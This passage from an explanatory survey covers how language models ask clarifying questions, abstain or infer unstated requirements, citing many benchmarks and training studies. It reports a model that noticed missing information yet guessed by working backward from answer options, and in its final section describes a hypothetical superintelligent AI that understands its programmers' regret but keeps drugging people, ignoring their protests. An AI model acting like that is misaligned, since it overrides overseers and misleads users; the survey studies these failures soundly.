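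With these numbers, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.9. If a wrong answer carried no penalty, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and with only two readings the assistant would never need to ask. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" therefore suits only one combination of the stakes and the burden of asking. Dong and colleagues tested estimating the value of each question instead, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on tasks that included choosing flights, shopping, and a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included confidence thresholds, which would be hard to retune for every new request.

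Under the formula, a question also has no value if its answer would not change what the assistant does. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both questions would reduce its uncertainty, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

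Stating an assumption instead of asking becomes more attractive when mistakes are easy to fix. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to users who can correct the assistant after it acts. In the 0.7 example, suppose the user would notice and fix a wrong booking, and that a fixed booking is worth 0.5 instead of 1. Acting now is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, and asking first adds only 0.15. But the user has to notice the mistake in time, which is much more likely if the assistant says which Saturday it booked. Coding and research agents can rely less on users to correct them, because they may take many steps before anyone checks.

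### Better inference and the number of questions

If better inference raises a model's confidence in the right reading from 0.7 to 0.95, it should ask less, but only if that confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but gives its preferred reading a probability of 0.95. With a 0.5-point penalty for asking, it answers because it estimates that asking is worth only 0.25 points. Asking was actually worth 1.5 points, so the model loses an average of 1 point per request. Models made over-concentrated guesses in the Wavelength game, which suggests they may also give too little probability to other readings of a request and so ask too seldom.

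Better inference can also mean that a model should ask more questions. A model that detects both readings of "next Saturday" should ask which one is meant if a mistake would be serious, whereas a weaker model that detects only one has no basis for asking. The number of questions a model asks therefore doesn't show whether it has improved. A useful test has to include both requests that need a question and requests that don't.

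### Size, training and unanswerable questions

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* introduced AmbiEnt, a 2023 dataset of ambiguous sentences and an early test of whether models notice several readings at all. Even GPT-4 usually failed to spell out the different readings correctly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly useful as a starting point.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test, *AbstentionBench*, which gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They counted different training stages of the same model separately. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. A model passes by abstaining, which can mean admitting that it doesn't know, pointing out the problem, covering several possibilities or asking for clarification.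 The scores therefore measure whether models notice a problem more than whether they ask about it. On most datasets, models rarely abstained when a question was answerable.

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that scale made almost no difference to how often models abstained. The table shows the average share of unanswerable questions that different versions of Llama 3.1 abstained from answering. Some versions are from Meta, which developed Llama, and others are from Tülu 3, an open project that published its models after each stage of post-training.

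| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | – |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% | – |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 53% | 67% | – |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% | – |
| Meta's instruction-trained model | 66% | 64% | 68% |

Meta's models support the conclusion that there is "no benefit from scale", but the Tülu models don't. At every stage of Tülu's post-training, the 70-billion-parameter model abstained correctly 14 or 15 points more often than the 8-billion one. Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, and the larger model may have learned more from them. Even so, the table suggests that the effect of size depends on the post-training, and that the conclusion is too strong.

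Reasoning training had a clearer effect, making models less likely to abstain when they should. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, while DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version trained to reason, abstained on 46%. Qwen2.5 32B abstained on 71%, and its reasoning version, s1.1, on 43%. The 24% average fall that Kirichenko and colleagues report is the mean of these two differences in percentage points. Both reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable questions.

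Two pairs are weak evidence, and the method may have exaggerated the second fall. When s1.1 finished reasoning, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer", which could discourage a model from saying that there isn't one. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66%, about the same as most of the ordinary models.

Two of the benchmark's six categories cover underspecified questions. In one, the background information lacks a necessary detail, and in the other, the question doesn't make clear what the user wants, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a college basketball tournament without naming a team. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 69% of the first kind and 82% of the second, but on only 53% of questions with a false premise, so false premises were harder for it than missing information.

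How often models abstained on questions with missing background varied widely between datasets. The same model abstained on 91% of school maths problems with the background removed, but on only 53% of graduate-level science questions. On medical questions with the patient's details removed, some models hardly ever abstained. The maths problems were open-ended, while the science and medical questions came with answer options, which may make a model more likely to pick one. Most types of abstention improved during Tülu's supervised fine-tuning, but abstention on missing background fell sharply, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

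In some failures, the model noticed that information was missing but answered anyway. One maths problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, without being given the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 noted that the length was missing, tried several lengths, worked backwards from the answer options and finally chose one. Kirichenko and colleagues found more generally that models could express doubt in their reasoning and still give a definite answer.

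A newer study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about reasoning training. It compared reasoning and instruction-trained versions from six open model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models could write freely and were warned that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-trained versions were better at abstaining overall. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than people, who took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones.

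The reasoning models typically needed no more than about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. Some of the remaining reasoning may have done harm, for example if the model kept trying to solve a problem that had no solution. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4's accuracy on implicatures, where the exchange contained enough information to work out the answer. It seems less helpful when only the user can supply the missing information.

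### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used the same questions to test whether models recognise ambiguity and how they respond to it. They took 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one condition, ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they responded to it, and a separate model checked whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

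Most models labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly when asked to judge them, but when asked to answer them, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made clarifying questions even rarer. An assistant that searches the web before replying might show the same pattern.

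The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, for three reasons. Most models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their apparent success came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The answering prompt also told models to answer directly, which discourages questions. And a reply that named all three actresses, or stated which film the model had assumed, would still count as an answer, so the study doesn't show how often models picked one interpretation without saying so.

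Models also noticed some kinds of ambiguity more than others. Compared with people, they too often attributed ambiguity to shared names and too rarely to the scope of a question. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle, and a model that overlooks this has no reason to ask which one the user wants.

All ten models were old by May 2026, when the study appeared, and none had built-in reasoning. They included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, on ambiguous questions from a related dataset. Each model could either answer or ask questions of a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. Above the "low" setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly with more effort.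 Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the interpretation they had already chosen.

The models asked few questions even though they hadn't usually worked out what the user meant, as shown by REVOIR, a method that asked more questions and got more answers right. REVOIR applies the value-of-asking rule directly. It has the model write five guesses about the user's intention and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to possible questions, estimates how much each reply would improve the final answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

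Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a version that asked whichever question would most reduce uncertainty about the user's intention. It was about as accurate as REVOIR when the first answer was final, but with GPT-5.4-mini, this version and another uncertainty-based method asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could correct an answer, REVOIR was the only method tested with Llama 3.1 8B that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. But the users were simulated by language models, and real people may be less patient or less clear.

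These experiments show that the problem persists in newer models than those Su and Cardie tested. But the newer models in the comparison (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) are the smaller members of their families. The flagship models of late 2026 may ask more often, or choose better when to ask.

### When one question is not enough

Many requests lack several pieces of information, so the assistant also has to decide when to stop asking. Huang and colleagues studied this in August 2026 with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, using GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and several open models. The number of questions a model needs depends on answers it doesn't have yet. In a longer version of their swimming-animal example, the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. The model can identify the shark by asking only whether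 the animal has gills, but to identify the penguin it also has to ask about eggs and feathers.

Models were good at noticing that something was missing. In the logic problems, they wrongly judged that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time on average. As in Su and Cardie's study, however, the question drew attention to the possibility that something was missing. Models were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number over four times as often as they overestimated it.

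The models also struggled to identify which facts they needed. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the logic problems with two missing facts, or more than 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. They solved the problems when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask.

A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, a wrong first question followed by a useful one led to enough information almost as often as a useful first question, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points. Stopping early was a bigger problem. As the number of missing facts grew, the correlation between how many turns a model took and how often it found enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. Models that took more turns may also have been stronger in other ways, so the correlation alone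 doesn't show that forcing a model to continue would help.

When models followed diagnostic pathways from medical guidelines, asking questions in the wrong order also lowered their accuracy, even if they eventually learned every necessary fact. With pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Some models used the answers better than others, identifying the hidden object in Twenty Questions more reliably from identical transcripts.

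In another sign of progress, current models reliably solved the simpler school maths problems even with several quantities missing, so Huang and colleagues had to write harder ones. The simpler problems have few quantities and simple links between them, which makes a gap easy to locate. Everyday requests seldom have so few things to ask about.

### Training models to ask

Models are reluctant to ask partly because of their training, so researchers have tried to train them to ask when a request is ambiguous. Training examples are hard to find because someone has to decide which requests deserve a question. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids human labels by giving each request to five different language models. The system treats the request as potentially ambiguous if even one answer differs in meaning from the others, and as probably clear otherwise. Another model judges separately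 whether the request seems complete, and a further check settles disagreements.

Models can disagree because one makes a factual error, which asking the user a question would not fix. They can also agree because they all make the same unwarranted assumption. The two signals conflicted for 52% of the training examples, which suggests that it is hard to identify ambiguous requests automatically.

When a request seems to need clarification, the system writes three possible questions and simulates answers to them. It keeps the question whose answer would bring the five models closest to agreement. Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 of the resulting examples to train Llama 3.1 8B, first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. The table compares the trained model, also called CLAIM, with untrained ones on three test sets. "Whether" is the percentage of correct decisions about whether to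 ask. "What" is the percentage of questions that targeted the right missing information, as judged by another model.

| | ClariLM-test: whether | ClariLM-test: what | IN3: whether | IN3: what | CLAMBER: whether | CLAMBER: what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 25.0 | 78.7 | 30.5 | 54.9 | 33.0 |
| CLAIM 8B | 81.9 | 56.8 | 87.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.7 | 21.2 | 82.9 | 31.6 | 53.1 | 28.5 |
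| Qwen3 14B | 73.8 | 26.3 | 79.6 | 19.0 | 62.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.9 | 54.4 | 84.3 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| Always asking | 61.9 | – | 88.0 | – | 50.0 | – |

Training improved decisions about whether to ask by 20.5, 8.3 and 10.3 points. The last row gives a comparison based on the share of requests in each set that need a question. On IN3, 88% of requests need one, so a program that always asked would narrowly beat CLAIM. The gain on ClariLM-test is more convincing, since CLAIM scored 20 points above that strategy. On CLAMBER, where half of the requests need a question, CLAIM was still wrong about a third of the time.

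In the Qwen3 rows, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 28 to 33 points higher than the 8-billion one on choosing what to ask. Decisions about whether to ask improved less consistently with size, and on CLAMBER the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion one. Larger models may be better at working out what information is missing without improving as much at judging whether it matters.

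M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose which questions to ask, using requests whose missing details they knew. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model then questioned a simulated user that had the full description. The model's reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the final description it wrote.

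When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Without any questions, it recovered about 14% before and after training, so almost all of the gain came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better what the user wanted. After training, its questions were also at least 20 words longer on average, so users had more to read.

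Training did not teach the model when to stop asking questions. It had to continue until it reached its question limit or the user lost patience. When the researchers later let it choose when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details. Training with users who might stop answering early didn't help either. With such users, the resulting model recovered 65.9% of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

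Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models to stop reasoning once they had established whether information was missing. The training rewarded correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalised any reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models largely kept their ability to answer. The training examples came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so it is unclear how well this behaviour would carry over to ordinary requests.

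The image-description training did help with human users. In a study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce a photograph by writing a request and answering the assistant's questions. With the trained model, they got significantly closer to the photograph while answering fewer questions and spending less time. The assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant decided to stop, so the study tested the model's choice of questions but not its ability to decide whether to ask one.

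## Filling in unstated requirements in longer tasks

An assistant answering a single question usually has one or two unstated requirements to infer, and the user reads the answer right away. An agent building software or writing a research report may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work. It infers many requirements along the way, and its early choices limit its later ones.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a coding agent, "Add a page where customers can cancel a booking and get their deposit back." Customers who cancel on the day of the booking are supposed to lose their deposit, but the owner doesn't think to mention it. The agent reads the existing code, finds nothing about late cancellations and assumes that every cancellation gets a refund. It sets up a database that doesn't record when a customer cancelled, writes an email promising the money back, and connects the page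 to the payment service. Then it writes tests that check that every cancellation produces a refund, and they all pass. The owner tries the page by cancelling a booking for next month, and it works. Nobody notices the mistake until a party cancels an hour before dinner, and by then fixing it means changing the database, the email and the tests.

The agent could have avoided this by knowing what restaurants usually do, by asking before it started, or by telling the owner what it had assumed.

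### What models supply without being told

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. It used three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), with 20 plausible requirements for each. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements, and automatic checks tested the outputs for all 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. This standard is strict, since meeting a requirement 90% of the time would not count. On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when the prompt left a requirement out.

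Models guessed requirements about format most often, in 70.7% of cases, but guessed only 22.9% of those that apply just in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Other examples are the restaurant's rule about late cancellations and a case in *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), where someone at a medical appointment turns on Do Not Disturb but may still want calls from emergency contacts. Such requirements are easy to miss in a quick trial of the finished product, because the situation may not come up.

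Stronger models guessed unstated requirements somewhat more often. The reasoning model o3-mini met the standard in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3 70B. These models come from different developers, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested several sizes of GPT-5 on 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums, such as a photo of a ceiling fitting with the question "How do I remove this?", and on versions rewritten to include the missing details. The rewriting raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 21.2% to 43.0% and GPT-5's from 48.0% to 57.6%. The missing details therefore hurt the smallest model most, but GPT-5 Mini, which is between them in size, gained only 7.8 points. The rewrites also described the pictures, and some named a product or video game, so part of the gain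 may come from easier recognition rather than a better understanding of what the user wanted. Web search added 7.6 points to GPT-5's score on the original questions, less than rewriting did.

Sometimes the unstated requirement is in the agent's materials but isn't obvious. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of moving old software to a new system, the agent carried over rules that the old code stated directly. It missed others that depended on optional parameters or on settings loaded when the program started, including a rule that prevented users from deleting certain codes. If the restaurant's old software had kept its cancellation deadline in a settings file, an agent could have overlooked it in the same way.

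It is also hard to say which unstated requirements an agent should have inferred. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, treats a requirement as inferable if agents skip it in no more than half of their attempts. By this standard, a requirement that is ambiguous for today's agents could become inferable for next year's. The standard also cannot detect when an agent recognises a requirement but still skips it.

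### When a new model guesses differently

Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left a model's behaviour stable or improved it. But accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, for example, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. When other parts of the prompt changed, accuracy also varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

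A stronger new model can therefore meet more unstated requirements overall and still miss one that a particular developer relied on. Suppose a travel company notices that its assistant always mentions visas, so it never asks for this in the prompt. The next model might give better advice in general but stop mentioning visas, and an average score would not reveal the change.

Stating every requirement in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. A few requirements conflicted with one another, but models also neglected many that had no obvious conflict. These figures compare a long list with a single stated requirement, so they don't show that leaving a requirement out is better on average.

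Yang and colleagues searched for the best subset of requirements to state, which raised Llama's accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The method works partly by leaving out requirements the model already meets by default, so a developer would have to repeat the search after each model update.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. In one test, current coding agents did much better when given complete requirements.

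### Asking before the work starts

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models in October 2026 on 100 software projects, based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid the freelancer at least $4,000. Each model received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then built the software alone, and passed only if the software met every requirement tested.

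OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the most projects (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%). The table shows how two of the cheaper models did with different access to the client.

| | No contact | Questions before coding | Questions during coding | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

When given all the requirements, both cheap models did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra did when it had to ask for them. With only 100 projects, the differences could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra cost about $5.39 per project, compared with about $0.10 for GPT-5.6 Luna when both models had to ask questions first.

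Agents probably guess better than their near-zero scores without client contact suggest. The tests required a particular format for inputs and outputs, so an agent could guess the client's wishes well and still fail.

The agents also stopped asking too soon, even though they had been explicitly instructed to clear up critical details. In typical conversations, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the agent stopped asking questions. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem, since agents gave wrong answers about only 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained.

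Which missing details matter most depends on the task. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied this in software repair by removing different kinds of information from real problem reports. When an agent couldn't ask questions, removing information lowered its success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as a crash message, was most strongly linked with success, followed by guidance on how to make the repair and then a description of the correct behaviour. An error message may help most because it narrows down where to look. The estimates were imprecise, so this ranking is tentative.

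A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user could copy or look up, such as an error message or the Python version. Unanswerable ones were often about a program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run.

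As the number of questions grew, a smaller share were answerable and success levelled off. The researchers suggest that poor questions add irrelevant material, which cancels out the benefit of useful answers. Their training experiment supports this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions and passed the answers to a separate coding agent, whose model stayed the same.

| Source of questions | Repairs that succeeded | Average number of questions |
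|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Same model, trained without a reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Complete report given | 41.6% | – |

GPT-5 wrote more useful questions than GPT-5 Nano, but the trained model matched GPT-5 with roughly 40% fewer questions. The trained model asked about errors in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

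More questions would probably have helped in *SWE-Clar*, but in the repair study extra questions eventually stopped helping. The repair reports lacked at most a few kinds of information, and the agent had to ask everything at once. Upwork clients had much more to explain, and agents could follow up on their answers. Under the value-of-asking rule, asking therefore remains worthwhile for longer in a large project.

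Models also differ in how readily they ask. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two details from tasks in existing benchmarks and let agents question a simulated user. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. On tasks that required online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 passed all of the complete versions, but only 47% of the incomplete ones when it could not ask and 78% when it could. The fall to 47% is not typical of everyday requests, because the researchers deliberately removed many details that were essential to the tasks.

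On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out, because a phrase such as "the file" sometimes led agents to assume they knew which file the user meant.

The instructions also affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. It asked 266 when the prompt described a user waiting to help, but only 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. It also completed less of the work with the executive prompt. Some of the model's failure to ask therefore comes from its instructions, which a developer can change without a new model.

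### Early assumptions and late corrections

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a report about calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They express the loss as an upper limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of learning the missing information after t steps, and C(t) is the share of those steps that depended on it. If 60% of the agent's steps so far depended on its assumption about refunds, the owner's correction is worth at most 40% of what it would have been at the start. This is a simplification because it assumes those steps can't be undone, and an agent can often rewrite code.

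Gulati and colleagues measured the effect by inserting the missing information at fixed points in tasks drawn from Pu and colleagues' set. The table gives the share of tasks requiring online tools that models completed at least once in three attempts. A missing goal means the agent hasn't been told what to produce, and a missing input means it hasn't been told which data or file to use.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
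|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was valuable only near the start of a task. Information about inputs was only three points better than none by 30% of the way through, although Gulati and colleagues say it kept its value until about halfway. Each column covers at most 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On software repairs, supplying a missing rule or limit raised success from 56% to 68% even 90% of the way through, so Gulati and colleagues go too far in saying that any information arriving after the midpoint is worse than none.

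Agents that could choose when to ask questions asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Li and colleagues also found evidence for asking questions early. Both models they compared passed far fewer projects when they could ask while coding, perhaps because they confused abandoned assumptions with the client's actual requirements. But about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the original Upwork conversations, so an agent can't rely on early questions alone. It also needs to revise its work when it learns of a requirement late.

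Ordinary chat has the same problem when users reveal their requirements gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents.

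When an instruction was split across several messages, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received it in full at once. They kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in one message, so rewording was not the main cause. With the pieces spread across messages, their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that answer even after the user supplied the facts.

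When instructions were given gradually, larger models lost nearly as large a share of their performance as smaller ones. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.5% and Llama 3.3 70B lost 35.8%, while GPT-4o-mini lost 43.8% and GPT-4o lost 42.1%. The larger models still did better overall. On programming, for example, Llama 3.3 70B scored 51.6% with gradual instructions, compared with 21.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

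Repeating the requirements helped only partly. GPT-4o averaged 93.0% on four of the tasks when it got the full instructions at once and 59.1% when it got them gradually. When the user restated everything in a final message, it reached 76.6%. By then it had all the information it needed, so its earlier attempts were probably still hurting its performance. A user who has corrected a model several times may do better to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

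Newer models have improved a little. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Training that directly targeted premature answers helped more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer until it had enough information. Its accuracy with instructions given gradually rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, with no change in model size.

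### When the user sees only the result

A test suite can reveal that software does the wrong thing, but a research report has no equivalent. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) studied this problem with deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. The study first looked at how three junior researchers revised questions after an unsatisfactory report. The original questions had most often left out the scope, such as a period or population. The next most common omissions were precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

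The researchers then removed these details from questions in three benchmarks and scored the reports against the original, complete questions. Leaving out the scope or the technical terms usually did more harm than leaving out preferences. The table shows the results of removing all three kinds of detail. "Unaware" means the agent answered without any sign of noticing that details were missing.

| Agent and benchmark | Score, complete question | Score, details removed | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
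|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu, ScholarQA | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, ScholarQA | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
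| Tongyi, ResearchQA | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi, ScholarQA | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi, DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Scores fell by 26% to 65%. Some of the missing details were impossible to infer, so these losses don't measure how well agents infer a user's meaning. When "a fungus" replaced the name of a species, no agent could have known which one the user meant. In such cases, the agent should ask or say what it assumed, but the agents usually did neither. GPT-5.4 asked most often, and the scoring may have penalised it for this, because a reply that only asks for clarification is unlikely to score well against the original question.

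Wen and colleagues concluded that agents trained specifically for research depend more on complete questions, because the higher-scoring agents generally lost more points when questions were incomplete. But those agents also had more points to lose, and the proportional losses on ResearchQA were similar, at 63% for the 8-billion-parameter DR Tulu and 65% for the general-purpose GPT-5.4.

Checking a report's citations may not reveal that it missed an unstated requirement. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited sources that supported the report's claims did not change significantly when the question left out a requirement. One question asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell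 from 0.83 to 0.42.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more of their score than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. The agents may have noticed only the most serious gaps, which would have lowered the scores whatever the agents wrote. The scores also don't include any credit for letting the user correct a stated assumption, as the restaurant owner could have done before any customer used the page.

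## Understanding what was meant and acting on it

If the agent had guessed the restaurant's rule about late cancellations, the gap in the owner's request would have done no harm. Examples like this are the basis for expecting better pragmatic inference to reduce specification risk, the risk that a flawed request leads a system to do something its author didn't want. The argument has three premises:

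1. The system infers what the author meant.
2. That inference governs what the system does.
3. The inference is right.

Research on implicature and missing requirements mostly measures what models infer, but the value of better inference depends on how often models act on it. Suppose a model correctly infers what users want from 70% of incomplete requests and acts on 90% of those inferences. It does what the user wanted 63% of the time. A model that infers correctly from 95% of requests and acts on its inferences just as often would reach about 86%. If it acted on only 60% of them, it would reach 57%, and users would be worse off than with the first model.

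When a model knows what the user wants but does something else, the cause is not the request but, often, the way developers scored the model in training. A score can omit something the developers wanted, just as a request can omit something the user wants.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The dispute over whether understanding leads to compliance is older than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whichever future scores highest on a function its user defines. The user wants to save their mother from a burning building. As a safeguard, every function heavily penalizes futures in which the user presses a "regret button". A burning beam then crushes the user as they reach for the button, and because they never press it, this future still scores well.

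A common reply is that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its user meant, so its designers would only have to tell it to be friendly.

Rob Bensinger argued in 2013 that a superintelligent AI may know what people meant and not care. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes a standard example, in which programmers give such an AI the goal of making humans happy and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The AI listens to people's protests and understands that its programmers now regret the goal. It doesn't change its behaviour, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want. Better understanding makes its predictions more accurate without changing its goal.

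GPT-4 reopened the argument in 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now consider alignment easier than they had thought, since GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. His claim was about specifying human values, and he stressed that MIRI had never expected AI to misunderstand them. People had thought it very hard to put even an approximate account of human values into a form a computer could use, and GPT-4 appeared to contain one that anyone could consult.

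This matters for assistants because a developer could train or restrain one model using another model's judgement of what a user would want. It would be too late to do this if the first model able to make that judgement were already a dangerous superintelligence.

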